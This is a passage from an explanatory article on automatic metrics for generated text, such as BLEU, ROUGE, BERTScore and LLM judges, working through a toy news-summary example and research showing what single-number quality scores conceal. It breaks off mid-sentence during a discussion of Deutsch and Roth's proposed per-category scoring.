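# Single-number quality scores for generated text: what they hide, and the alternatives that score content and qualities separately

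## How a generated text gets a single score

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write, such as those that summarise news stories, translate documents, answer questions or hold conversations. Since the early 2000s, researchers have mostly used automatic metrics to judge how well these programs write. An automatic metric is a procedure that takes in a text and returns a score. BLEU, published in 2002, became the usual metric for translation, and ROUGE, published in 2004, became the usual one for summaries. BERTScore followed in 2019, and since 2023 many researchers have used large language models to score texts. All these methods usually produce one number for a whole text, or one number for a whole system, averaged over many texts.

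The *candidate* is the text being evaluated. The *source* is the program's input, such as the article to summarise or the sentence to translate. A *reference* is a text that a person wrote for the same task, as an example of a good answer. Suppose the task is to condense a news report about a court ruling into one sentence. An editor writes the reference: "The court fined Acme 5 million euros on Monday for selling unsafe toys". A program produces candidate A, which is the same sentence with "9 million" in place of "5 million". Only one of its thirteen words is wrong, but that error changes the size of the fine.

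Researchers wanted a single number for practical reasons. In *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) complained that committees of human raters changed from one evaluation to the next, and that nobody could say whether a 4 on a five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on a seven-point one. Two years later, Lin estimated in *ROUGE* that even a simple manual evaluation of summaries on a large scale would take more than 3,000 hours. Once the reference texts exist, a metric takes seconds and produces the same score every time. Ehud Reiter of the University of Aberdeen recalls in RetroEval's *Proceedings of the 1st Symposium on Natural Language Generation Evaluations* (2026) that none of the 25 papers at the 1990 conference on language generation contained a structured quantitative test. By 2010, the wider field expected translation papers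 to report BLEU and summarisation papers to report ROUGE.

*The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) sorts metrics into those that compare wording, those that compare numerical representations of meaning, and those that ask a language model to judge the text. Metrics trained on human ratings differ enough to count as a fourth family.

### Counting shared words

A surface-overlap metric compares a candidate with at least one reference and ignores the source. It counts the n-grams, or runs of *n* consecutive words, that the candidate and reference share. For example, "The court" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "The court fined Acme" is a 4-gram.

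BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Plain precision is easy to cheat. A candidate that consisted of the word "the" thirteen times would have perfect single-word precision against the Acme reference, because "the" does occur there. BLEU therefore clips the count: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference, which cuts the thirteen matches to one. The precision for each length *n* is then

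pₙ = clipped n-gram matches / n-grams in the candidate

and BLEU combines the precisions for lengths one to four in a geometric mean:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. With *c* for the length of the candidate and *r* for the length of the reference, it is

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Without BLEU's brevity penalty, very short candidates would score far too high. Every word sequence in "The court fined Acme" also appears in the reference, so all four n-gram precisions are 1. But the candidate has four words and the reference has thirteen, so the penalty multiplies the score by e^(−2.25), lowering it to 0.105.

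Candidate A has the right length, so its penalty is 1. One word, two bigrams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams fail to match because they contain the wrong figure, "9".

| Length n | N-grams in candidate A | Found in the reference | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 12 | 0.923 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 0.833 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0.727 |
| 4 | 10 | 6 | 0.600 |

The geometric mean of the last column is 0.761, which most software prints as 76.1. This example applies BLEU to one sentence, but Papineni and colleagues intended it to score a system, so they add up matches and totals over an entire test set before dividing. The formula is fragile on a single sentence because one zero among the four precisions makes the whole product zero, so people who want sentence scores use a smoothed variant.

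ROUGE turns the question round. A summary ought to cover what the reference covers, so Lin divided by the number of n-grams in the reference, which gives recall. Present-day software usually reports precision and recall together with their harmonic mean, F1:

recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = matching n-grams / n-grams in the candidate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

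ROUGE-1 applies these formulas to single words and ROUGE-2 to bigrams. For candidate A, precision, recall and F1 are all 12/13 (0.923) under ROUGE-1 and 10/12 (0.833) under ROUGE-2, because the candidate and reference are equally long. The three values differ when the lengths differ. "The court fined Acme" has a ROUGE-1 precision of 1, a recall of 4/13 (0.308) and an F1 of 0.471, so a published "ROUGE score" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three it is.

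ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the length of the reference gives recall, and its length divided by the length of the candidate gives precision. Lin showed the advantage with the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. Their longest common subsequences have three words and two words, so ROUGE-L is 0.75 for the first and 0.5 for the second. For candidate A, the subsequence is every word except the figure, and ROUGE-L is again 12/13. When there are several references, ROUGE uses the candidate's highest score against any of them.

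Other metrics in the family compare different units or use different matching rules. chrF counts matching runs of characters, so a word that differs only in its ending still gets partial credit. METEOR also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the candidate into the reference.

### Comparing meanings

Exact matching handles paraphrase poorly. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to motivate a semantic-similarity metric, which takes a candidate and a reference, as BLEU does, but compares them as vectors.

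BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A pretrained language model such as BERT then assigns each token an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its use in that sentence; "bank" next to "river" has a different embedding from "bank" next to "loan". The closeness of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. Each token in the reference takes the highest cosine that it reaches with any token in the candidate, and the average of these maxima is recall. Precision runs in the other direction. With xᵢ for the tokens of the reference x and yⱼ for those of the candidate y:

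R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The matching is greedy, so two tokens may be matched to the same one. An optional weighting makes rare words count more than common ones. In candidate A, the "9" added nothing to the ROUGE score, but here it adds its cosine similarity with the nearest token in the reference, most likely the "5".

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range because even unrelated sentences have fairly similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured a baseline *b*, the average score over a million random pairs of sentences, and rescaled each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). If *b* were 0.85, a raw 0.95 would become 0.67. Rescaling does not change the ranking of systems, but it changes how good a score looks, so readers have reason to check whether a published BERTScore is raw or rescaled.

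### Training a metric, or prompting one

BLEU and BERTScore follow formulas that their inventors chose, whereas developers build a learned metric by training a model to predict human ratings of texts. COMET-22, a widely used example in translation, turns the source, the candidate and the reference into sentence embeddings and outputs a predicted rating. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that its training data are human scores from the 2017 to 2019 editions of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and one other collection of ratings. COMETKiwi, a related metric, compares the candidate with the source alone, so it can be used when there is no reference translation. The drawbacks of learned metrics, as Zhang and colleagues argued when they presented BERTScore as an alternative, are that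 human ratings are expensive and that a model fitted to one collection of them may do badly on a new kind of text.

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. The user writes a prompt containing the candidate, usually the source and sometimes a reference, along with grading instructions, and the model replies with a mark on a scale or a choice between two candidates. The instructions may also ask about one quality at a time, such as fluency. Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that judges agree better with people when the prompt also asks for reasons for the mark, and that two prompts about the same quality can produce different scores. The mark can also be calculated from a list of errors the model finds. Under the WMT (2026) rules for this year's evaluation task, a score starts at 100 and loses 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so if a judge flagged only the fine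 in candidate A, as a major error, the candidate would score 90. The organisers planned to run Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, among other models, as baselines for that task.

These last two families overlap. MetricX-25, for example, belongs partly to both because it is a 12-billion-parameter language model that Google fine-tuned on human ratings.

### Testing metrics against people

A BLEU of 0.761 has no meaning in itself. It is useful only to the extent that higher scores go to texts that people find better. Checking whether they do is called meta-evaluation. Researchers have people rate a set of candidates, run the metric on the same candidates, and measure how well the two sets of scores agree. For most translations at WMT in 2025, annotators placed a slider between 0 and 100, with guidance that 0 meant "broken", 33 "flawed", 66 "good" and 100 "perfect". Human ratings are the standard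 by which the metric is judged. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2025) ranked that year's systems by automatic metrics and stated that the human ranking would be more reliable and would replace its own.

Several statistics measure how well a metric agrees with human judgments. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relationship between the two sets of scores is to a straight line. Rank correlations use only the order of the items. One of these, Kendall's tau, is the number of pairs that the metric and humans order the same way, minus the number they order differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs they order the same way. Suppose people rank four systems P, Q, R, S from best to worst and a metric ranks them P, R, Q, S. The metric reverses one of the six pairs, Q and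 R, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83, and its tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

Soft pairwise accuracy, now the main measure at WMT for comparing systems, is a refinement that accounts for close calls. If the human ratings barely separate Q from R, a metric that ranks them in the wrong order has made only a minor mistake. The measure uses statistical tests to estimate how confident we can be from the human ratings that one system beats another. It does the same with the metric's scores, then deducts credit in proportion to the gap between the two levels of confidence.

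All of this can happen at two levels. At the system level, the items are whole systems, each with an average score over a test set, and the metric has to rank them. At the segment level, the items are individual texts or passages. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a yearly workshop on spoken-language translation, describes its segment-level measure as a metric's ability to pick the best of several translations of one source.

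A metric can be good at comparing single translations and bad at ranking whole systems, or the reverse. Suppose system X is better than system Y by 2 points out of 100 on every segment, and the metric's score for each translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single segment, the metric scores X's translation higher only about 53% of the time. Over 400 segments, most of the random error cancels, and the metric's averages rank X higher about 92% of the time. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, so if the metric also overrates every translation from Y by 3 points, a longer test set makes the wrong ranking more likely. Perrella and colleagues warned of a possible bias of this kind in favour of systems that use an automatic score to choose among several drafts.

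The 2025 WMT results show that the best metric depends on whether the task is to rank translation systems or to score individual segments. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs. Strong LLM judges were best at ranking systems. At the segment level, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, which measure semantic similarity, and chrF, a ten-year-old metric that measures character overlap, took the top places, ahead of trained metrics that had led in earlier years. The organisers called the result surprising and said it needed further analysis. It comes from a single year and from source texts they had deliberately chosen to be hard to translate, so it does not establish that the older metrics are better in general.

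Another reason for caution is that many tests compare only a few systems. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and the ratings of native English speakers on Chinese-to-English translation, but they compared only five translators, two of them human. A high correlation is easy to get with so few points, especially when the people were presumably much better than the machines of 2002. Zhang and colleagues had 16 German-to-English systems, on which BLEU correlated with human scores at 0.971 and BERTScore's F1 at 0.999. They had only five Turkish-to-English systems, on which BERTScore's precision correlated at 0.791 and its recall at 0.054. Two parts of the same metric should not differ that much, and the most likely explanation is that five systems are too few to give a reliable correlation. Oliva and colleagues also found that BLEU and ROUGE were first validated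 only at the system level, which gave no evidence that either could grade an individual text.

### What researchers use

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) give the fullest picture of current practice in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. They collected 14,171 papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, used three language models to extract the evaluation methods from each, and kept 3,334 papers on the thirty most common text-generation tasks. To check the extraction, researchers annotated 110 papers by hand. The annotators and the models agreed about the use of LLM judges in 95% of these papers, about human evaluation in 90%, and about automatic metrics in 75%. The last figure was lower largely because the models had included papers that were not about text generation. Among papers that both the annotators and the models considered relevant, agreement about automatic metrics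 was 92.5%.

About 95% of the 3,334 papers used automatic metrics. LLM judges appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation declined over the period from 51% to 43%. LLM judges do not appear to be replacing human raters, since papers that used one were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human evaluation too, after Yang and colleagues controlled for task, year and conference. The task made a larger difference, with translation papers about half as likely as other papers to involve human raters.

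BLEU, a word-counting formula from 2002, appears in 81.5% of the translation papers overall. Its share fell from 88.6% in 2020 to 61.8% in 2025, by which time COMET had reached 39%, but BLEU was still the most common metric in translation research. Yang and colleagues attribute its continued use partly to old datasets with a single reference per item, for which an overlap score is quick and repeatable, and they advise keeping BLEU for comparison with earlier work. In *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015*, Reiter recalls a senior researcher who agreed that such metrics did not mean much but used them anyway because they made it easier to publish papers and win grants.

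Of the 3,334 papers Yang and colleagues examined, 679 used an LLM judge, and 254 of those (37.4%) reported checking it against human ratings. Yang and colleagues give the share as fewer than 8% because they count all 3,334 papers, most of which used no LLM judge and so had nothing to check. Among the 433 papers that had both a judge and human raters, the share is 58.7%. The separate figure of 16% for 2025 is also worded as a share of all papers from that year. Since 46% of them used a judge, it implies that about 35% of the papers with a judge validated it, close to the rate for the whole period. The count of 254 is approximate, because human annotators who looked for such checks in a sample of papers agreed with one another only 76% of the time. Of the 179 papers that had both kinds of evaluation but did not compare them, 76% had measured at least one quality both ways, so most of them had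 data they could have compared.

Papers are also vague about which quality a score measures. In a sample of 50 papers with 183 mentions of metrics, two annotators could agree on a stated quality, such as fluency or factual accuracy, for only 21% of the mentions. The rate was lowest for the most common metrics. Authors named a quality in 12% of cases for BLEU, 11% for ROUGE and none for BERTScore. The quality they named also varied from paper to paper. BLEU was used to measure coherence in one, relevance in another and the retention of content in a third.

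## What is lost when quality becomes one number

Authors rarely name the quality that a score measures, so readers have to work out for themselves what they can learn from it. Critics of single scores think readers can learn very little, because quite different texts can receive the same score and nobody can identify a text's strengths from the score alone. They add that any total implies a weighting of faults, such as how many clumsy phrases are as bad as one wrong figure, and that evaluators seldom state this weighting. Readers also differ in the faults they can tolerate, so no single weighting suits them all.

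### Different texts, same score

The Acme reference, "The court fined Acme 5 million euros on Monday for selling unsafe toys", is enough to show the point about ties. We can compare three more candidates with candidate A.

| Candidate | Change from the reference | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "9" for "5" | 0.923 | 0.833 | 0.923 |
| B | "dangerous" for "unsafe" | 0.923 | 0.833 | 0.923 |
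| C | omits "5 million euros" | 0.870 | 0.762 | 0.870 |
| D | omits "on Monday" and "unsafe" | 0.870 | 0.667 | 0.870 |

B means the same as the reference and A gets the fine wrong by 4 million euros, yet they tie on all three ROUGE variants because each has one word out of thirteen that doesn't match, which makes two bigrams fail to match. C and D each keep ten of the thirteen words in the right order, so both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/13 under ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, even though C omits the size of the fine and D omits what was wrong with the toys. ROUGE-2 gives C and D different scores, but only because of where the words were cut, regardless of what they meant. C's missing words were next to each other, so the cut creates only one bigram that is absent from the reference ("Acme on"), whereas D's two cuts create two.

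The gap between the BLEU scores for B (0.842) and A (0.761) comes from word position, even though the ranking looks right. "Unsafe" is the second-to-last word, so it belongs to fewer 3-grams and 4-grams than "5" does, and changing it lowers the score less. A candidate that spelled the correct figure as "five" would score 0.761, the same as A.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, worked out how many ties of this kind BLEU allows. If a candidate has *k* words and *b* of its bigrams match, cutting it at every bigram that does not match leaves *k* − *b* pieces. Rearranging these pieces loses no matches, so at least (*k* − *b*)! orderings have the same score or a higher one. Their example had 18 words and 10 matching bigrams, which gives 8!, or 40,320 orderings. Some translations from a leading system of 2005 had more than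 10⁷³. The number shrinks as translations get closer to the reference, and for candidate A it is only 3!, or 6. But closer translations can still tie when one word is substituted for another. Candidate A would still score 0.761 if its "9" were replaced with "900" or "purple".

The problem also occurs in real output. According to the reference translation, Iran had announced that Kharazi would boycott a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system's translation left out the boycott. It matched 27 single words, 20 bigrams, 15 3-grams and ten 4-grams. Another system's translation kept all the information but used phrases such as "will not attend", and it matched 24, 19, 15 and 12. Two judges scored how much meaning each translation preserved, giving the first 3 and 2 out of 5 and the second 5 and 4.

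### The exchange rate inside a total

ROUGE-1 weights every word equally, so leaving out "on" lowers the score as much as leaving out "5". Callison-Burch and colleagues made the same complaint about BLEU, which penalizes dropping a content word no more than dropping a grammatical one. This equal weighting is a by-product of counting words, and presumably nobody decided that the losses were equally harmful.

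Scores based on lists of errors at least show how many minor errors count as much as a major one. This year's WMT rules deduct 10 points for a major error and 2.5 for a minor one, so four minor errors equal one major error. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) follows an earlier convention that deducts 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for a punctuation error, so it takes five minor errors to equal a major one. A translation with two major errors loses 20 points under the WMT rules and 10 under the earlier convention, while one with nine minor errors loses 22.5 and 9. Two evaluators who agree about every error could therefore rank the two translations differently if they use different weights.

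If a total score is *T* = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂, a gain of w₁/w₂ points in quality q₂ makes up for a loss of one point in quality q₁. Economists call this ratio the marginal rate of substitution. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a public ranking of language models around it. Those models classified texts or answered questions rather than writing at length, but the arithmetic is the same. They measured each model's performance, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. To set a default rate for trading memory against performance, they ordered the models by performance, divided the difference in memory between each pair of neighbours by the difference in performance, and averaged the results. If the average is half a gigabyte per point of performance, each gigabyte saved counts as two points. By default, performance then gets half the total weight and the other four measures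 share the rest, but users can change this.

The ranking depended heavily on the weights. On the task of recognising positive and negative opinions, a large model called T5 had a performance score of 73.2 and ranked third of seven, while a small, fast model called FastText scored 53.3 and ranked last. When Ma and colleagues gave more weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third and overtook T5, although the measurements had not changed.

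Converting each measure to standard deviations from the average before combining them still sets an exchange rate between the measures, one that depends on how widely the models happen to differ on each. Ma and colleagues tried this on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and the resulting rate was a poor one. A program that always gave the most common answer ranked above BERT, even though its performance score was 32.4 and BERT's was 64.8. The program was fast and used little memory. It also got perfect scores for fairness and robustness, because those tests check whether a model's answer changes when the wording of the input does, and its answer never changed.

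A single score sets a rate at which one quality can make up for another, but that rate is not always constant. BLEU multiplies its four precisions together, so the value of an extra match depends on how high each precision already is. With a learned metric or an overall mark from an LLM judge, the trade-off between a wrong figure and an awkward phrase may change from one text to the next, and it is harder to find out because there is no formula to consult.

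### Readers who need different things

In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) described people who choose language models as consumers, each with a utility function that assigns a value to every combination of properties. One person may prefer a large model that is right 95% of the time, while another may prefer a smaller model that is right 90% of the time. They concluded that no ranking could satisfy everyone, and proposed that leaderboards publish the separate measurements and let users set the weights.

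How much a fault in a text matters also depends on who is reading and why. An investor in Acme needs to know the size of the fine and would choose D over C, while a parent who owns the toys needs to know that they are unsafe and would choose C. In translation, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, expect legal and scientific documents to need accuracy and literary ones to benefit from a more natural flow. Lim and colleagues suggest that fluency may matter most in informal conversation. Neither group surveyed readers, but these examples are hard to dispute.

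Readers who weight qualities differently will rank two texts differently only if each text is better at something. If one is at least as good as the other in every respect, any sensible set of weights puts it first. The harm a single score does therefore depends on how often the texts or systems being compared trade one quality for another.

### A bad metric and a perfect total

Critics often conflate two complaints. The first is that a particular metric measures the wrong thing. If ROUGE gives A and B the same score, that is a flaw in ROUGE, and a metric that recognised synonyms and checked figures would distinguish them. Many of the failings that Oliva and colleagues collected from earlier studies are also flaws in particular metrics. Embedding-based metrics may treat a sentence and its negation as similar, and LLM judges may give high marks to polished answers that are factually wrong.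 Better metrics could in principle fix all of these failings.

The other complaint is that even a perfect metric's score wouldn't show which facts a candidate is missing. The Acme reference can be divided into five facts: the court fined Acme, the fine was 5 million euros, it came on Monday, the offence was selling toys, and the toys were unsafe. A perfect metric would give 0.8 to a candidate with any four of these facts and 0.6 to a candidate with any three, so five different combinations of facts would score 0.8 and ten would score 0.6.

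A total score can hide which quality a translation lacks, as an example with human ratings from Lim and colleagues shows. They list three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book", each marked out of 25 for accuracy and for fluency. One uses the verb for "gave", which is less exact than "issued", and scores 23 for accuracy and 25 for fluency. Another uses the exact verb in a tense that Germans mostly keep for formal writing, and scores 25 for accuracy and 23 for fluency. Both total 48, so even if the ratings are sound, a reader who sees only the total cannot tell the inexact translation from the stiff one. The third scores 24.3 for accuracy and 24.7 for fluency, so it ranks first if the two qualities count equally. It would rank below the stiff one if accuracy had more than about 71% of the weight, and below the inexact one if accuracy had less than about 19%.

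Whether a metric agrees with human judgments is a separate question from whether quality should be a single score. ROUGE's poor agreement with human judgments does not show that single scores are a mistake. Even a single score that matched human judgments perfectly would hide which fault a text had.

### The case for one number

People who defend single scores point out that choosing a system requires a ranking, as when a company can afford only one translation system. Developers make such choices constantly, and Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, designed their metric so that teams could check the effect of daily changes and discard bad ideas. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, call it an oversimplification to reduce text quality to one value, but their own method, which avoids weights, leaves some ways of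 generating text unranked. The need for a ranking is a good reason to calculate a total when making a decision. It is a weaker reason to publish only the total, because readers could calculate that themselves from the separate scores, which they can't recover from the total.

A more technical defence is that averaging cancels noise. Papineni and colleagues stated in a footnote that BLEU needed to match human judgment only when averaged over a test set. If a system writes "East Asian economy" and every reference has "economy of East Asia", BLEU penalises a good phrase. But this happens to all systems, so the errors should largely cancel out when systems are compared.

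Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compared how often human ratings and automatic metrics picked the wrong system from a pair. They treated human ratings as unbiased but noisy, and metrics as biased but consistent. Over 1,324 pairs of translation systems, BERTScore was about as reliable as 600 human ratings per system. That is a real advantage, because people need many ratings to detect small differences. Even annotators who rated every sentence without noise would need at least 10,000 ratings to detect a gap of one point out of 100. Over 136 pairs of summarisation systems, however, ROUGE picked the wrong one 29.6% of the time and BERTScore 33%, and nearly all of this error was bias, which a larger test set would not remove.

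The Acme candidates show how such a bias can arise. Suppose one system gets a figure wrong in every twentieth sentence and another uses a harmless synonym in every twentieth. If their sentences are otherwise alike, they will have the same average ROUGE-1 score, however many sentences are scored. Averaging over more sentences also doesn't separate the qualities that a score combines. For summaries, Wei and Jia's human standard was itself an average of ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, so a metric that predicted it perfectly could still give a fluent but unreliable summariser the same score as a clumsy but faithful one.

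### Do good texts tend to be good at everything?

If different qualities rank texts in much the same order, a single score loses much less than the critics claim. The broadest evidence that they do comes from Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022), in *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*. They gathered 270,000 scores from nine datasets covering dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. For each input, they ranked the systems' outputs separately by each metric and each human rating, such as readability or fidelity to the content. They then measured the distance between two rankings as the share of output pairs placed in opposite orders. A distance of 0 means full agreement, and unrelated rankings would average 0.5.

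| Rankings compared | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two human ratings of different aspects | 0.16 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 |
| A human rating and an automatic metric | 0.35 |

Human ratings of different aspects disagreed on only about one pair in six. Colombo and colleagues had expected these aspects to be independent, and they suggest that systems tend to be good or bad on all aspects at once. They also trained a model to predict each human rating from all the automatic metrics combined. Its predictions rarely had a correlation above 0.4 with the actual ratings, and the other human ratings were much better predictors. A paper that reports BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore side by side may therefore have measured roughly the same thing three times. The study predates the spread of LLM judges, so it cannot show whether their scores are closer to human ratings.

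Human ratings of a text's different qualities may agree partly because raters who like the text mark it up on everything. Lim and colleagues cite a common view among researchers that annotators can hardly tell accuracy from fluency. Wei and Jia note that when WMT once asked raters to score grammaticality and adequacy separately, the two scores ranked the systems differently.

Whether accuracy and fluency rise together also depends on which systems are compared. Flamich and colleagues plotted human ratings of both for the systems at WMT 2024. Among the weaker systems, the more accurate ones were also more fluent. Among the best, the more accurate ones were less fluent, most clearly in English-to-German and Japanese-to-Chinese translation. To explain this, they defined naturalness as the resemblance between a system's whole output and text originally written in the target language. They proved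 that the highest achievable accuracy never rises as the required naturalness goes up, because a stricter requirement cannot improve the best option. They argue separately that the two actually conflict, since the most accurate possible output would match native writing only by coincidence. For example, translating the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" as "My teacher is nice" is natural but loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps that fact but sounds odd.

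Lim and colleagues found a similar reversal. Across their WMT translations, human ratings of accuracy and fluency had a correlation of 0.39, but among translations of the same source sentence, the correlation was negative for most sentences. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It probably happens because hard sentences lower both ratings and easy ones raise both, while translations of the same sentence all face the same difficulty. In a second collection, by learner translators, the overall correlation was close to zero, perhaps because more than 60% of the sentences had full marks on each quality.

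This seems to conflict with the results of Colombo and colleagues, who also compared outputs for the same input, but eight of their nine datasets were not about translation, and their systems may have differed more in quality. Part of the negative relationship is also arithmetic, because when texts have nearly equal totals, one that is better on one quality has to be worse on another. A single score is therefore a reasonable guide when some systems are much better than others, but a poor one for choosing among the few best, as buyers often have to do.

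Diagnosing one text is a different problem, and a strong correlation does not solve it. Suppose that accuracy *a* and fluency *f* vary equally from text to text. The covariance between their total and the gap between them is

Cov(a + f, a − f) = Var(a) − Var(f) = 0

whatever the correlation between *a* and *f*. A high total is therefore no guide to which of the two is weaker. A correlation of 0.8 does shrink the typical gap, to about 45% of what it would be if the qualities were unrelated, but an editor who has only the total still does not know which one to fix. Candidate A reads perfectly well, and its only fault is the figure.

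## What overlap and similarity metrics respond to

ROUGE and BERTScore compare words, although researchers usually report them to show that a summary contains the right information. Two texts can share many words but no facts. Candidate E for the Acme story reads, "Acme asked the court on Monday for 5 million euros over stolen toys". It contains none of the five facts in the reference, because Acme is asking for money and there is no fine. Ten of its thirteen words match, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 10/13, the same as that of candidate C, which omits only the size of the fine.

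Deutsch and Roth (2021), in *Understanding the Extent to which Content Quality Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, investigated how much of a real summary's score comes from facts it shares with the reference summary and how much from words that only show the two are about the same topic.

### Tracing a score back to pairs of words

They first wrote both metrics in the same form, as a list of word pairs. Each pair has one word from the reference, one from the candidate, and a weight. ROUGE-1 pairs identical words, gives every pair a weight of 1 and uses each word at most once. BERTScore's recall pairs each reference word with its closest match in the candidate, and the weight is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For both metrics, recall is the total weight divided by the length of the reference. Each part of a score therefore comes from a particular pair of words, so a reader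 can check the role each word plays in its sentence.

For that check, Deutsch and Roth used summaries from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conferences (TAC). In 2008, 58 systems each summarised 48 groups of about ten documents, and every group had four human-written references. Experts had already marked which phrases in the summaries and references expressed the same content unit, following the Pyramid Method, a manual way of comparing summaries fact by fact. Deutsch and Roth counted a pair of words as shared information if both words were in phrases marked with the same unit:

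share from shared facts = weight of pairs within the same content unit / weight of all pairs

For candidate C the share is 10/10, because all its matching words help state facts that are also in the reference. For candidate E it is 0/10.

On the 2008 summaries, shared facts accounted for an average of 25% of the ROUGE score and 15% of the BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, because a word that occurs several times can be paired in more than one way, and Deutsch and Roth chose the pairing that gave the highest share. Even so, only 4% of summaries got more than half of their ROUGE score from shared facts, and no summary got more than half of its BERTScore from them.

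Part of BERTScore's lower figure probably comes from how it matches words. It pairs every reference word with a candidate word, even if the candidate contains nothing related, and the cosine between unrelated words can be fairly high. These pairs add to the score without reflecting any shared fact.

### Topic words and statements

A second analysis replaced the experts with software that labels each word's grammatical role. Deutsch and Roth treated matching nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, numbers and noun phrases as signs of a shared topic. They counted only matching tuples as signs of shared information. A tuple is a verb together with its subject, its object or both, and it matches only if all its words do. They also ran this analysis on the output of two systems for CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with short summaries.

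| Type of match | ROUGE, TAC 2008 | BERTScore, TAC 2008 | ROUGE, CNN/DailyMail | BERTScore, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic words | 70.6% | 57.9% | 75.0% | 59.2% |
| Stopwords, such as "the" and "on" | 54.6% | 32.4% | 48.4% | 28.7% |
| Tuples | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.7% | 3.2% |

The ROUGE columns add up to more than 100% because one word can belong to several categories. In candidate E, for instance, noun phrases account for eight of the ten matches and stopwords for three, because the "the" in "the court" counts as both. Tuples account for no matches, since the court fines someone in one text and receives a request in the other.

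The 2.2% almost certainly understates how much information ROUGE picks up. "Reese ran" and "Reese sprinted" say nearly the same thing, but the verbs differ, so their tuples do not match. Facts inside a noun phrase, such as the nationality in "the Turkish journalist", count as topic. Deutsch and Roth acknowledged this gap but doubted that adding more kinds of tuple would change the results much. However, the share is more than ten times higher in the experts' annotations, which are a better guide.

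Credit for words like "the" and "of" adds to a summary's score, but it doesn't affect how summaries of the same story rank if they all earn the same amount. Across individual TAC summaries, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.59 with the Pyramid score, which experts assign based only on shared facts. Summaries with more of the right facts therefore tend to get higher ROUGE scores. But a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.4 doesn't mean that a summary contains 40% of the facts in the reference, or anything close to it.

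### Other metrics, and a proposed replacement

Many metrics are hard to rewrite as pairs of words, so Deutsch and Roth tested ten of them indirectly. They reasoned that a metric that measures information should correlate with the Pyramid score at least as strongly as with ROUGE. Nine of the ten correlated more strongly with ROUGE, by 0.12 to 0.29. METEOR, for example, correlated at 0.91 with ROUGE-1 and 0.63 with the Pyramid score. Most of the nine matched the Pyramid score about as well as ROUGE did, and none did much better.

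This is weaker evidence than the word pairs, because two programs that compare the same texts with the same references tend to agree whatever else they measure, and expert annotation adds some noise. The one exception was QAEval, which turns each noun phrase in the reference into a question and looks for the answer in the candidate. It had a correlation of 0.59 with ROUGE-1 and 0.57 with the Pyramid score. The gap was this small only because QAEval resembled ROUGE less than the other metrics did, and its scores were no closer to the experts' than ROUGE's were.

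The first analysis can be repeated for QAEval, because the metric's questions and answers also link phrases in the two texts. The better argument for QAEval is that, on average, 42% of its score came from shared facts, compared with 25% for ROUGE. However, the share varied between summaries and was below a quarter for 36% of them.

An earlier version of the study, Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, had a different proposal, which was to score each category of words separately. For a category *C*, such as numbers or tuples,

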